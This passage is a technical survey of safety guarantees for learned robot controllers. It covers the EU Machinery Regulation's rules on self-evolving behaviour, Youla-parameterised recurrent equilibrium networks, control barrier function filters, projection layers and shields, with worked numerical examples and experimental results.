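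However, an arm that slows to 0.25 every 0.4 seconds satisfies the formula even if it speeds up in between, and a learning algorithm rewarded for fast work could learn to do this. The engineer has to add that the speed must stay low until the person leaves.

Deadlines make rules easier to check. A recording can show that the arm broke the rule "never touch the worker's head", but no finite recording can show that it never will. If the rule is that the arm must "eventually" slow down, no finite recording can show a breach, because the arm might still slow down later. If the arm must slow down within 0.4 seconds, a recording can show whether it did so on that occasion. Engineers can also try to prove that a model of the arm follows the rule over a fixed number of steps.

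### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell robots in Europe will have to assess the hazards they can foresee from a machine changing its behaviour through learning, as well as those present at the time of sale. The requirement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 and calls such changes "self-evolving behaviour".

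The control system of such a machine must not make it act outside "its defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to express as a set of forbidden states, but the task is harder to define. The system must also be able to record data about the safety-related decisions its safety software makes, and the manufacturer must keep these data available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

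The Regulation comes close to requiring that a search stay inside the safe set. It forbids machines from changing their own settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. An arm that learned on a factory floor would therefore have to avoid dangerous policies throughout the search, not just at the end. The Regulation does not set a permissible rate of harm or prescribe a method. It also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, where much robot learning takes place.

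Manufacturers must follow special conformity assessment procedures if a self-evolving component that uses machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near. A network that only moves the arm, while a conventional device stops it, would not fall into this category. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after sale.

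In July 2026, the European Union amended the Regulation so that the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the amendment was meant to avoid assessing the same machine under two laws. Until the new requirements apply, the Regulation's general safety requirements still cover machines that use AI.

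### Harm that the labels or sensors miss

Thomas and colleagues explicitly leave out harm that the user never considered. Suppose the person labelling the hand-overs marks every collision but does not think about dropped tools. Releasing a knife early saves time, so policies that do this may score better. The algorithm will then tend to choose them, and the harm measure will stay at or below zero even when knives fall on the worker's feet. Thomas and colleagues warn about such unexpected links between the score and bad behaviour. More recordings will not help unless the labelling instructions change.

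Sensors can miss harm that a person would label correctly. A camera shows the soldering iron but may not show whether it is hot, so a safe hand-over and a dangerous one can produce the same image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that safety filters that work on latent states assume the latent state contains everything needed to recognise a violation. Accurate labels cannot supply the iron's temperature if the latent state lacks it.

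An overall limit on the rate of missed hazards may fail to reveal that a filter misses many hazards of one kind. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested filters in a task with a block that appeared only in the camera image. A filter that could not see the block still met its limit on all hazards together, but it let through a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused. For example, if the block causes 50 of 1,000 hazards, a filter that misses all 50 and catches the rest has missed only 5 per cent of the total.

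One remedy is to set a separate limit for each known type of hazard, which requires someone to list the types first. Better use of the images also helps. Of the three filters in the study, the one whose latent state retained information about the block refused the fewest safe actions at every tested limit except one, where all three tied.

### Safety rules in pictures and words

A robot driven by a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, can receive requests that its designer never anticipated, such as "clear the bench, but leave the glass alone". No fixed list of forbidden states will cover them all. A team at UMass Amherst hoped for interfaces that let users define bad behaviour through text, speech or conversation, and researchers have since tried versions on robot arms.

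In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid. A real robot arm swept small objects across a table with a brush and had to keep them out of the arrangement in the picture. The researchers trained the arm's model of the world on 1,300 recorded movements and used another 300, with labels computed from the objects' positions in the image, to teach it which scenes count as similar. The user could choose a new forbidden arrangement at any time, but the system still judged similarity by position, so a picture of a hot soldering iron beside a hand would not teach it about heat.

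*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) used written constraints instead. In a block-stacking task, the filter guided the arm to the cube named in the instruction at least 80 per cent of the time in every setting except the one with four blocks and vision-language observations. The arm completed the stack in far fewer attempts. Sometimes it knocked into blocks it had already stacked, and sometimes the filter itself steered the arm out of the camera's view, so the image no longer showed its full posture.

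Two other tasks included an object the arm had to avoid and a harmless one it could touch. In a grasping task, the arm touched the harmless object 74 per cent of the time and the forbidden one 26 per cent. In a wiping task, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent, respectively. The written constraint evidently influenced the arm, but contact rates of 26 and 38 per cent would be far too high if the forbidden object were a worker's hand.

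## Networks that keep the robot stable whatever their weights

Stability is one property that a designer can build into the search before it begins, by changing how the adjustable numbers determine the controller. For the leaning robot, the product w1·w2 acts as a single number, the gain, which sets how hard the robot pushes against its lean. Suppose the learning algorithm adjusts a free number v instead of the two weights, and a formula turns v into the gain:

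gain = 1.2 + tanh(v)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the gain lies between 0.2 and 2.2, which is the stable range for a = 1.2. The robot will therefore come back upright whatever v the algorithm returns, and the feasible set again contains every number. This technique is called reparameterisation. The designer could also keep both weights by setting v = w1·w2, and every pair of weights would then give a stable controller.

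The guarantee depends on a. If a is really 1.5, each step multiplies the lean by 0.3 − tanh(v), and this factor exceeds 1 for every v below about −0.87. A narrower formula restores the guarantee:

gain = 1.2 + 0.7·tanh(v)

The gain now lies between 0.5 and 1.9, which keeps the robot stable for every a from 0.9 to 1.5. However, the algorithm has fewer controllers to choose from. If a is 1.2, it can no longer use the gentler gains between 0.2 and 0.5, which would also have kept the robot upright.

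*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) applies a similar formula to a larger network. The formula subtracts the network's output at the target state from its current output and passes the difference through tanh. Whatever the weights, the target remains an equilibrium and the commands stay within the motors' limits. The robot could still move away from that equilibrium after a small disturbance, so guaranteeing stability requires a different construction.

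### A network that receives only surprises

The construction is the Youla parameterisation, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed separately for linear systems in the 1970s. It has three parts: a simple controller that already stabilises the robot, a model of the robot, and a stable network. To see how they work together, let d be a knock that the leaning robot receives during a step:

next x = 1.2·x + u + d

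The simple controller, called the base controller, pushes with u = −0.7·x, which halves the lean at every step. The model predicts the next lean as 1.2·x + u. When the next sensor reading arrives, the controller subtracts the prediction from it, and the difference is the knock d. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call this difference a surprise. The network, written Q, receives only the surprises, and the controller adds its output to the base push:

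u = −0.7·x + Q(surprise)

Suppose a knock tilts the robot by two degrees. The base controller alone halves the lean at each step, to 1 degree and then 0.5. If Q multiplies the surprise by −0.5, the extra push brings the robot upright in one step. If Q is badly trained and multiplies the surprise by 5, the lean jumps to 11 degrees. But the model predicted 11 degrees because its prediction includes Q's push, so the next surprise is zero and Q adds nothing. The base controller then halves the lean at each step, to 5.5 degrees and then 2.75.

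If the same network received the lean itself, it would topple the robot, because each step would multiply the lean by 5.5. Residual reinforcement learning uses this more direct arrangement, with a network that adds corrections to a base controller based on the ordinary sensor readings.

When the model is exact, Q's past pushes do not affect the surprises, so no feedback loop runs through Q and training Q cannot create an unstable loop. A stable Q turns limited knocks into limited pushes, and the base controller turns limited pushes into a limited lean.

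### When the model is wrong

If a is 1.5 but the model uses 1.2, the surprise is the knock plus 0.3 times the previous lean. Since that lean depends on what Q did earlier, Q reacts to the effects of its own pushes. The base controller alone would still be stable, multiplying the lean by 0.8 at each step. But with a Q that multiplies surprises by 5, the lean eventually grows by about 69 per cent at each step.

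The remedy is to limit how much Q can amplify a signal. According to the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their largest amplifications is below 1. When a is between 0.9 and 1.5, the path from Q's output back to the surprise amplifies a signal by at most 1.5, so the loop is stable if Q's largest amplification is below two thirds. As with the narrower tanh formula, allowing for more uncertainty about the robot's body leaves fewer controllers to choose from.

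Wang and Manchester (2021) proved a more general version for linear systems with uncertain parameters in *Youla-REN*. Their method requires the designer to calculate, from a model, both a base controller that works for every parameter value in the uncertain range and a limit on how strongly Q's output can affect the surprises.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The Youla parameterisation moves the problem from the robot to Q, which must be stable for every setting of its own weights. Barbara and colleagues ask for a strong form of stability called contraction. Take two copies of a system, start them in different states, and give them the same inputs from then on. The system is contracting if the distance between the copies shrinks exponentially:

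distance after t steps ≤ β·αᵗ·(distance at the start), with α below 1

For the leaning robot with its base controller, α is 0.5 and β is 1. The definition does not involve an equilibrium, so it suits a robot that has to follow changing motions instead of settling in one posture. Barbara and colleagues prefer it for learned controllers because it covers conditions that did not occur in training. They also require the system to be Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its inputs.

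They use a recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, for Q. It is recurrent because it carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, it combines this state linearly with its inputs and with the outputs of simple nonlinear units such as ReLUs. It is called an equilibrium network because the units may feed one another within the same step, so the network has to find outputs for them that are consistent with one another. Wang and Manchester used a simpler version in which each unit feeds only later ones, so a computer can calculate their outputs in order.

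Arbitrary weights could make such a network unstable. It is contracting if its weights satisfy a certain matrix inequality, but enforcing this during training is slow. A REN uses another reparameterisation to avoid this problem. The algorithm adjusts a matrix X whose entries can be any numbers, multiplies X by its transpose and adds a small positive amount to the diagonal. The result is always positive definite, much as a square plus a small positive number is always positive. The algorithm then calculates the REN's weights from the blocks of this matrix and a few other free numbers, and these weights automatically satisfy the inequality.

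Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, measured how much time this saves. They compared the REN with an older method that solves an optimisation problem at each training step to move the weights back into a stable set. With 140 units, one round of training took 36.76 seconds with the older method and 0.18 seconds with the REN.

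### Which stabilising controllers the family includes

A guarantee would be of little use if it excluded most good controllers. For the leaning robot with a = 1.2, the Youla form excludes no stabilising gain. Take any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2. Q can reconstruct the lean from the surprises by keeping a running value r, which it updates at each step:

r = (1.2 − k)·(previous r) + surprise

If the starting lean counts as Q's first surprise, r always equals x. Q then outputs (0.7 − k)·r, which changes the base push of −0.7·x to −k·x. This Q is stable exactly when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1. That is also the condition for k to stabilise the robot, so a stable Q of this form gives a stable robot.

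Wang and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for linear systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. Every contracting and Lipschitz Q gives a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop, and every controller that produces such a loop can be written in this form. The base controller needs an observer, a program that estimates the full state from the model and the sensor readings.

Barbara and colleagues extended the theorem to some nonlinear systems. Furieri's *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) proves a related result for robots that can be stabilised near one equilibrium. The result covers systems in which the command enters the equations of motion linearly, including many robot arms and mobile robots. The table lists what the family contains in each case, given a suitable base controller and, where needed, a suitable observer.

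| Robot and sensors | Kind of stability required | Controllers in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, partly observed | Contracting and Lipschitz | All that qualify and no others |
| Nonlinear, fully observed | Contracting and Lipschitz | All that qualify and no others |
| Nonlinear, partly observed | Total response at most a fixed multiple of the total input | All that qualify and no others |
| Nonlinear, partly observed | Contracting and Lipschitz | All that qualify, under further conditions, but also some that do not |
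| Nonlinear, fully observed, command enters linearly | Exponential return from nearby states | All that qualify and no others |

These theorems allow Q to be any stable system, but a REN of a given size can represent only some stable systems. Wang and colleagues proved that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz Q as closely as desired, as long as the inputs stay within a fixed limit.

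Furieri's result is easier to apply than the others because it requires only a linear controller that stabilises the robot's linearised equations. Engineers routinely design such controllers, but they rarely have one that stabilises a complicated robot from every state. However, the guarantee covers only some region around the equilibrium, and the theorem does not give the region's size. In the earlier example where x changes at the rate −x + x³, the region runs from −1 to 1. If the rate were −x + 100x³, it would run only from −0.1 to 0.1, and the equilibrium would still meet Furieri's definition.

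### What happened in training

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the closed-loop guarantees of different learning methods, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the robot is "none intrinsic". Several experiments have tested how much difference a built-in guarantee makes.

Wang and Manchester simulated a cart that has to balance a pole. The controller did not know the pole's mass, which could be anything from 0.2 to 2 times the cart's. They tried four kinds of network as Q, each with about 255,000 adjustable numbers, and compared their control costs with those of an optimal controller that knew the mass. The REN came within 0.55 per cent of the optimum after 250 rounds of training. An LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, finished 7.72 per cent above the optimum, and a plain recurrent network 9.31 per cent above. When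 the cart started from positions outside the training range, these two gaps grew to between 12 and 17 per cent, while the REN stayed close to the optimum.

The fourth network, a recurrent one with ReLUs, produced an unstable controller during training because nothing limited its amplification. This happened even though it received only surprises, so the Youla arrangement is not enough to guarantee stability without a suitable Q.

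They also gave the algorithm a score that rewarded bad behaviour. The score penalised only the square of the push, so the best-scoring policy was to do nothing and let the pole fall. The family contained no such policy, so the search found one that balanced the pole with little effort. The system sometimes settled away from the intended position, because the score did not penalise this and the guarantee did not rule it out.

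Barbara and colleagues studied a linear problem whose best controller lies close to the edge of the stable set. They trained Youla-RENs and residual networks in simulated runs of 100 seconds. After 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, the residual networks seemed to stabilise the system and had lower costs over 100 seconds than the base controller, but longer runs showed that they were unstable. The Youla-RENs performed well over long runs throughout training.

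A second cart-pole experiment showed the same problem when the pole's mass was uncertain. A residual LSTM handled heavier poles, but with the lightest ones it began to diverge after the training period ended. The Youla-REN, with a limit on its amplification, stayed stable and close to the optimum for every mass, even in runs eight times as long as the training runs. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a good observer, and therefore a good model.

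Those experiments used fairly simple simulations. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, added a REN to a conventional controller for a small racing drone. They trained the REN entirely in simulation, then flew the real drone in a strong artificial wind. The drone followed its course more closely than it did with two established controllers.

They also simulated 30 flights under each of several faults and disturbances. With a drone 30 per cent heavier than the model assumed, the two established controllers crashed in 7 and 10 per cent of flights, and the new one never crashed. Under a sideways force of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight, the established controllers crashed in 7 and 27 per cent of flights. The new controller crashed in 3 per cent, despite its stability guarantee. That guarantee depends on the conventional controller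 stabilising the drone, which is hard to ensure when the rotors are already at full thrust.

### Changing the weights while the robot moves

The guarantee applies when the network's weights stay fixed. Switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable. Suppose the robot's state is two numbers, p and q. One controller sets the next p to 2q and the next q to zero. The other sets the next p to zero and the next q to 2p. Either controller alone brings the robot to rest within two steps. If they alternate, starting with the second, a robot that starts at p = 1 and q = 0 reaches q = 2, then p = 4, then q = 8.

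Wang and colleagues point out that a random search over their family of networks tries only stabilising controllers, which could make it suitable for learning on a physical robot. Each trial would have to keep the same weights from start to finish, or the designer would need a rule for switching them.

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) provides such a rule. The robot may adopt a new controller only when its state is close enough to rest, and the more strongly the new controller reacts, the closer to rest the state must be. The rule also limits how much each change may disturb the robot, and these limits must shrink quickly enough for their combined effect to stay finite. If a new controller does not meet the condition, the robot keeps the old one.

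### How contraction can be lost

In the table's fourth row, a contracting Q does not guarantee a contracting robot. Barbara and colleagues show this with a system that has one state and a constant disturbance of 2:

next x = 0.5·|x| + u + 2

The observer uses the same equation without the disturbance, which it does not know about, and never corrects its estimate with a measurement. The base controller does nothing, since the system is already contracting without it. Q responds to the surprise s, which is the measured x minus the observer's estimate, with

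u = min(2.5 − 5s, 0)

If x starts at 0 and the estimate at −1, x settles at about −1.4. If x starts at −1 and the estimate at 0, x keeps cycling through roughly 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The two runs receive the same disturbance but never converge to each other, so the closed loop is not contracting.

The absolute value causes this by making the surprise depend on Q's earlier pushes, even though the observer has the right equation for the system. Without the absolute value, those pushes would cancel out of the surprise. The controller could also avoid the problem by predicting each reading from the previous one, but this option requires a robot that can measure its whole state, as the sensor in this example does.

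Barbara and colleagues proved that a weaker guarantee still holds. Two copies of the system given the same inputs approach each other until the distance between them is at most a fixed multiple of the largest unknown disturbance. Full contraction holds when there are no such disturbances and no errors in the initial estimate. They suggest measuring or estimating as many disturbances as possible, because the robot still responds smoothly to known disturbances.

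The difference could be important for a robot near people. With the same weights and in the same steady wind, one robot might stand still while another, started in a different posture, swings from side to side. Testing a robot from one starting posture would then reveal little about how it behaves from another.

### A stable robot can still hit someone

With the badly trained Q described earlier, the robot was stable but not safe. After a two-degree knock, it leaned 11 degrees before coming back upright, so it would have hit anyone within reach of a five-degree lean.

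Limiting Q's amplification can prevent this if the designer knows how large the knocks are and where the person stands. Suppose each step brings a knock of at most two degrees, a is exactly 1.2, and Q multiplies the latest surprise by a number no larger than γ in either direction. The base controller halves the lean at each step, so the lean can never exceed

(1 + γ)·2/(1 − 0.5) = 4·(1 + γ) degrees

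If γ is below 0.25, the robot never reaches five degrees. The same limit on γ would not protect someone standing closer, at three degrees, because knocks could take the robot to almost four degrees even if Q did nothing.

In Furieri's experiment, a cart had to carry a pendulum past two round obstacles to a target. Three kinds of controller, each with about 7,300 adjustable numbers, were each trained five times from different random starting points. Furieri's stable design reached a lower loss with less training than the other two, while an ordinary network became unstable in one of its five runs. However, the obstacles appeared only as a penalty in the loss, so the stability theorem would still hold for a controller that drove the pendulum into one. Furieri notes that safety limits need separate methods.

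Some qualities that make a stable controller good could be harmful near people. Wang and Manchester tested their cart against a constant outside force. Two linear controllers let the force shift the cart from its target, while the trained Youla-REN compensated for the force and kept the cart close to the target. If a robot arm's controller compensated in the same way while a worker's forearm was trapped under the gripper, the arm would press harder to reach its target.

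## Limiting the robot's actions instead of its weights

A safety filter can keep a badly trained network from doing harm by correcting its dangerous commands before they reach the motors. The policy that moves the robot is then the network and the filter together, so the designer can leave the weights unrestricted and specify only which actions are safe in each state. Many safety filters use a control barrier function.

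### The nearest allowed action

Suppose the leaning robot must stay within one degree of upright, and a is exactly 1.2. The designer writes down a function that is positive inside this limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it:

h(x) = 1 − |x|

Every action must then satisfy

h(next x) ≥ ρ·h(x)

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. If h starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there at every later step. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this definition for systems that move in steps. A larger ρ makes the robot approach the limit more slowly.

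With ρ = 0, the lean may go all the way to the limit in one step but no further. Since the next lean is 1.2x + u, the allowed pushes are

−1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x

At x = 0.9, the allowed pushes range from −2.08 to −0.08. If the network outputs a push of 0.3, applying it would increase the lean to 1.38 degrees. The filter replaces it with −0.08, the nearest allowed push, and the lean becomes 1 degree. With ρ = 0.5, the next lean may be at most 0.95 degrees, so the filter lowers the push to −0.13.

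A robot with many motors needs a small optimisation at every step:

choose the u that minimises ‖u − proposed u‖², subject to the barrier condition

This is a quadratic program, and it has a simple answer when there is only one condition and the action enters it linearly. Consider a walking robot whose controller sets its velocity v. Let h be the gap between the robot and a person, and let n be the arrow of length 1 that points from the person to the robot. In continuous time, the barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

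n·v ≥ −κ·h

If κ is 2 per second and the gap is 0.3 metres, the robot may approach the person at no more than 0.6 metres per second. If the network outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the person and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

A computer applies this condition only at separate moments, so h could fall slightly below zero. Yang and colleagues proved that the possible error approaches zero as the time steps get shorter.

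With several conditions, a computer usually has to solve the quadratic program numerically. In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) point out that this is hard to do in real time when there are many motors and conditions, and that the solution can jump abruptly from one state to the next. They propose a smoother rule and train a network to approximate it. The same network can be used on any robot with the same number of commands and conditions, but an ordinary approximation may violate the conditions in some states.

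### When the motor is too weak

Now suppose the motor can push by at most 0.1 in either direction. At a lean of half a degree, the body's own motion would increase the lean to 0.6, and the strongest push is just enough to bring it back to 0.5. Beyond half a degree, the lean grows whatever the network or the filter does. Even with the strongest push at every step, a robot that starts at 0.6 passes one degree at the ninth step.

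A filter that still protects |x| ≤ 1 would detect this too late. At 0.9 degrees, it allows pushes between −0.1 and −0.08. The strongest takes the lean to 0.98 degrees, where the robot needs a push of −0.176, more than the motor can deliver.

The function 0.5 − |x| is therefore a control barrier function for this robot, but 1 − |x| is not. The designer has to shrink the protected set to |x| ≤ 0.5 because the robot cannot stay at a lean of 0.9, even though that lean harms nobody.

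Finding such a set is much harder for a real robot. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence* that nonlinear robots need case-by-case analysis, and that methods that divide the states into a grid scale poorly with the number of state variables. Engineers can train a second network to act as the barrier function, but they must then verify that network too.

### Correction inside the network

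The designer can also make the correction the network's last layer, known as a projection layer. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula for this. For the leaning robot, let p be the push that the earlier layers propose, and let L and U be the lowest and highest allowed pushes. The last layer returns

u = p + max(0, L − p) − max(0, p − U)

At x = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the result is −0.08, as before. But because the formula is now part of the network, the learning algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the corrected push and adjust them accordingly. Every weight setting gives a policy that meets the barrier condition, much as every v gave a stable gain in the formula with tanh.

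Min and Azizan also proved that if the original networks can approximate every continuous policy, the same networks with the layer added can approximate every continuous policy that meets the conditions.

In one simulation, a unicycle, a vehicle that drives forward and turns, had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. The starting controller ignored the obstacles. Correcting its actions with a quadratic program gave a path cost of 948, and the calculations for the test set took 579 milliseconds. HardNet gave a cost of 519 and took 2.7 milliseconds. Neither method broke a constraint. The quadratic program only keeps the actions close to the original controller's, whereas HardNet is trained to lower the cost of the whole path. A plain network trained with penalties had a lower cost of 480 but broke the constraints.

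The formula applies only when the constraints are independent of each other and there are no more two-sided constraints than network outputs. A robot with two velocity commands and three obstacles exceeds this limit. When Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated such a robot in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, HardNet broke constraints in about 3 per cent of the test cases.

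The paper's own layer calculates one candidate correction for each constraint alone and one for each combination of n constraints, where n is the number of commands. With ten constraints and three commands, this makes 10 + 120 = 130 candidates. The layer discards those that break any constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the original commands.

Zhao and colleagues also train a second network to set how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, the role κ played in the earlier example. When they fixed this number by hand, the quadratic program scored 1,095 with a cautious value and 379 with a better one, where lower is better. Their trained controllers averaged 226 over five training runs, though the runs varied widely, and none broke a constraint. The trained controllers took 11.3 seconds to compute the test set, modestly less than the 13.6 seconds the quadratic program took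 with the better value.

Both methods need the allowed actions to form a convex set at each step. This condition fails when a person stands straight ahead and the robot may pass on either side, because the average of a left pass and a right pass leads into the person. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) allows several separate convex pieces. One network proposes an action and another estimates its distance from each piece. The last layer then moves the action into the piece that seems nearest, skipping any that are empty. If the second network is poorly trained, the robot may perform worse, but the action still lies in an allowed piece.

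ShardNet was tested in simulation on a point mass that moves along a line, with its acceleration as the action. The controller had to imitate a given policy without leaving a safe region made of two convex pieces. A network with plain training imitated the policy almost perfectly but left the region. A method that repairs an unsafe network raised the imitation error to 0.8. ShardNet's error was 0.3, and it was safe before training began.

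In a harder test, a trained network defined the safe region. Chung and Kousik ran the controller for ten steps from each of 3,000 starting states. The controller never failed with either of two formally verified networks. With an unverified network, about 20 runs broke the safety limits, and in about five the layer found no allowed action. Even for this simple system, the allowed set had between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that the projection is slow and that they have tried it only on systems with few state variables.

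### Checking a black-box robot at a few corners

These layers generally need equations for the robot's motion. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) removes this requirement by extending an earlier method, POLICEd RL. The extended method surrounds the forbidden region with a buffer zone and makes the network affine there, so that its output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. A ReLU network already consists of affine pieces, and the method ensures that the whole buffer lies in one piece.

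For the leaning robot, the designer can check the whole buffer with two tests, without knowing the value of *a*. Suppose the buffer runs from 0.8 to 1 degree, and the network pushes by −0.1 at 0.8 degrees and −0.3 at 1 degree. Tests at those two leans give next leans of 0.86 and 0.9 degrees. Because the network and the body are both affine, any starting lean between 0.8 and 1 degree leads to a next lean between 0.86 and 0.9.

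A real robot's response is not exactly affine. If it differs from an affine one by at most ε, the result at each corner of the buffer must satisfy the limit with a margin of 2ε. One ε covers the error at the corner, and the other covers the error at the states in between.

The extension accounts for inertia. A force changes a pole's acceleration at once but its angle only later, so a pole that is moving fast near the limit will cross it whatever the controller does. The buffer therefore includes speed as well as angle, and allows less speed closer to the limit.

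In a simulated cart-pole system, the pole's angle had to stay below 0.2 radians. The buffer covered angles from 0.1 to 0.2 radians, and its upper limit on the pole's speed fell from 1 radian per second to zero over that range. Including the ranges for the cart's position and speed, the buffer had only 12 corners. The researchers estimated ε at 0.53 from samples. At each corner, the controller had to slow the pole at a rate of at least 1.06 plus ten times its speed, in radians per second squared. None of the plotted runs that entered the buffer with this controller passed 0.2 radians, but some with an ordinary network did.

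They also simulated a space shuttle landing. The new controller landed the shuttle softly, while with the ordinary network it hit the ground too fast. The method needs no optimisation at run time, because the controller is still just a network.

Unlike HardNet, it does not make every weight setting safe. Training has to find weights that pass the corner tests, and safety is not guaranteed until it does. The method handles one affine constraint and assumes the robot responds without randomness. It also protects only motions that enter the buffer within its speed limits. If the samples miss a state where the robot behaves unusually, the estimate of ε may be too small, in which case the proof will not hold.

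### Shields, predictive filters and backup controllers

Correcting commands outside the network works with any controller, including one someone else trained. A shield, for example, replaces a dangerous command with one from a backup controller. If the backup for the leaning robot is u = −0.7·x, the shield replaces the dangerous command at 0.9 degrees with a push of −0.63, and the lean falls to 0.45 degrees. The nearest-action filter would have left the robot exactly at its limit, so the shield leaves more room for error, though it changes the command more. Min and Azizan object that shields often reduce performance, and that training usually cannot account for how the weights affect the override.

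A predictive safety filter simulates what could happen after a proposed push. Suppose the robot with the weak motor is leaning 0.45 degrees and the network proposes a push of 0.05, which would increase the lean to 0.59. The filter simulates the strongest possible pushes back from there and finds that the lean still grows past one degree. It then looks for the push closest to 0.05 that still lets the robot recover, which is −0.04. The designer did not have to work out the half-degree limit beforehand.

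This works only if the filter simulates enough steps ahead. From a lean of 0.59 degrees, five steps of pushing back bring the lean to only 0.72 degrees, so a filter that simulated five steps would accept the dangerous push. The lean passes one degree at the tenth step. A designer can prevent this error by requiring every simulated plan to end in a set of states where the robot can stay. Wu and colleagues note that predictive filters need a model of the robot and that optimising a whole trajectory at every step can take a lot of computation.

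Their own filter avoids this by learning from simulated failures. They trained one network as a backup controller to keep a four-legged robot safe while a second network tried to make it fail. A third network learned to estimate how safe each action was. At run time, the filter looks for the action closest to the main controller's output that the third network rates as safe. If it finds none, the backup controller takes over.

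Wu and colleagues tested the filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in a game against a person. One player tried to reach a line and the other tried to block the way. The robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The controller and filter ran 50 times a second on a small onboard computer. The robot achieved its aim in seven of ten rounds in each role, and it avoided safety violations in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender. Without a filter, a controller trained with penalties avoided them in only three rounds as attacker and five as defender. The filtered robot did much better, but the filter did not guarantee safety.

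### A network that relies on its filter

A filter can keep a robot safe without making its network safe. For example, a network might always propose a push of 0.3. The filter corrects the push whenever the robot's lean reaches one degree, and the robot then stays at that angle indefinitely. If the score rewards only staying within the limit, it gives the learning algorithm no signal to change the weights. Without the filter, the next step would take the lean to 1.5 degrees, and the robot would soon fall.

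Yang and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated robot that had to cross a field of obstacles. They trained some controllers with a filter, some with penalties for actions that the filter would have corrected, and some with both. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on during the test | No filter during the test |
|---|---|---|
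| Neither filter nor safety penalty | not tested | 51.4 |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The controller trained only with the filter did worse without it than one trained with no safety method. Adding the penalty largely solved this problem. But in tests without a filter, the penalty alone did almost as well as the two together, so the filter contributed little to what the network learned. The difference was larger when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, at 91.7 per cent for both together and 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone.

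They then used both methods to train a controller for a Unitree G1 humanoid and removed the filter before running it on the real robot, partly because noisy estimates of the robot's state make filters hard to use. The G1 walked around obstacles even when it was commanded to walk into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre-high stairs, where a controller trained without the barrier terms stumbled. However, nothing enforces the barrier condition once the filter is removed, and 73 of 1,000 runs in the simulated test failed without it.

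*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that a network may come to depend on its safety filter, but argues that this is not a problem if the filter stays in place. The designer then certifies the network and filter as one system and never runs the network alone.

Adding the filter only after training can cause other problems. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, a network steered towards a gap between obstacles, and the filter intervened too late to stop the robot getting stuck. Wu and colleagues added their filter to controllers trained without it. In the simulated attack-and-defence game, one of these controllers won 68 per cent of its games without the filter but only 46 per cent with it, and was no safer. It kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections disrupted its play. The controller trained with the filter won 77.5 per cent.

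*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not limit what the network can eventually achieve. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one. Such a filter never alters the best safe policy, so that policy is still available during training. A real filter may block some safe actions and so exclude good policies, or it may let dangerous actions through.

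*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the network together, including for a humanoid. The network has no safety term in its reward and learns from the results of the corrected actions. The filter learns from stored experience that includes earlier unsafe steps, so it does not forget them as the network improves. Because the filter is still learning, this training is better suited to a simulator than to a robot with people nearby.

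### Wrong models and missed people

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction often leaves the robot right at its limit, where a small modelling error can take it past. Suppose the filter uses a = 1.2, but a load has raised the real value to 1.5. At 0.9 degrees, the corrected push of −0.08 takes the lean to 1.27 degrees instead of 1. If the network keeps pushing the wrong way, each step turns the lean x into 0.3·x + 1, and the lean settles at about 1.43 degrees, so a robot with a strong motor exceeds its limit but does not fall.

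The designer can prevent this by allowing for every value of a from 0.9 to 1.5. At 0.9 degrees, the filter then cuts the push to −0.35. For the robot with the weak motor, allowing for the same range shrinks the protected set from half a degree to a fifth of a degree.

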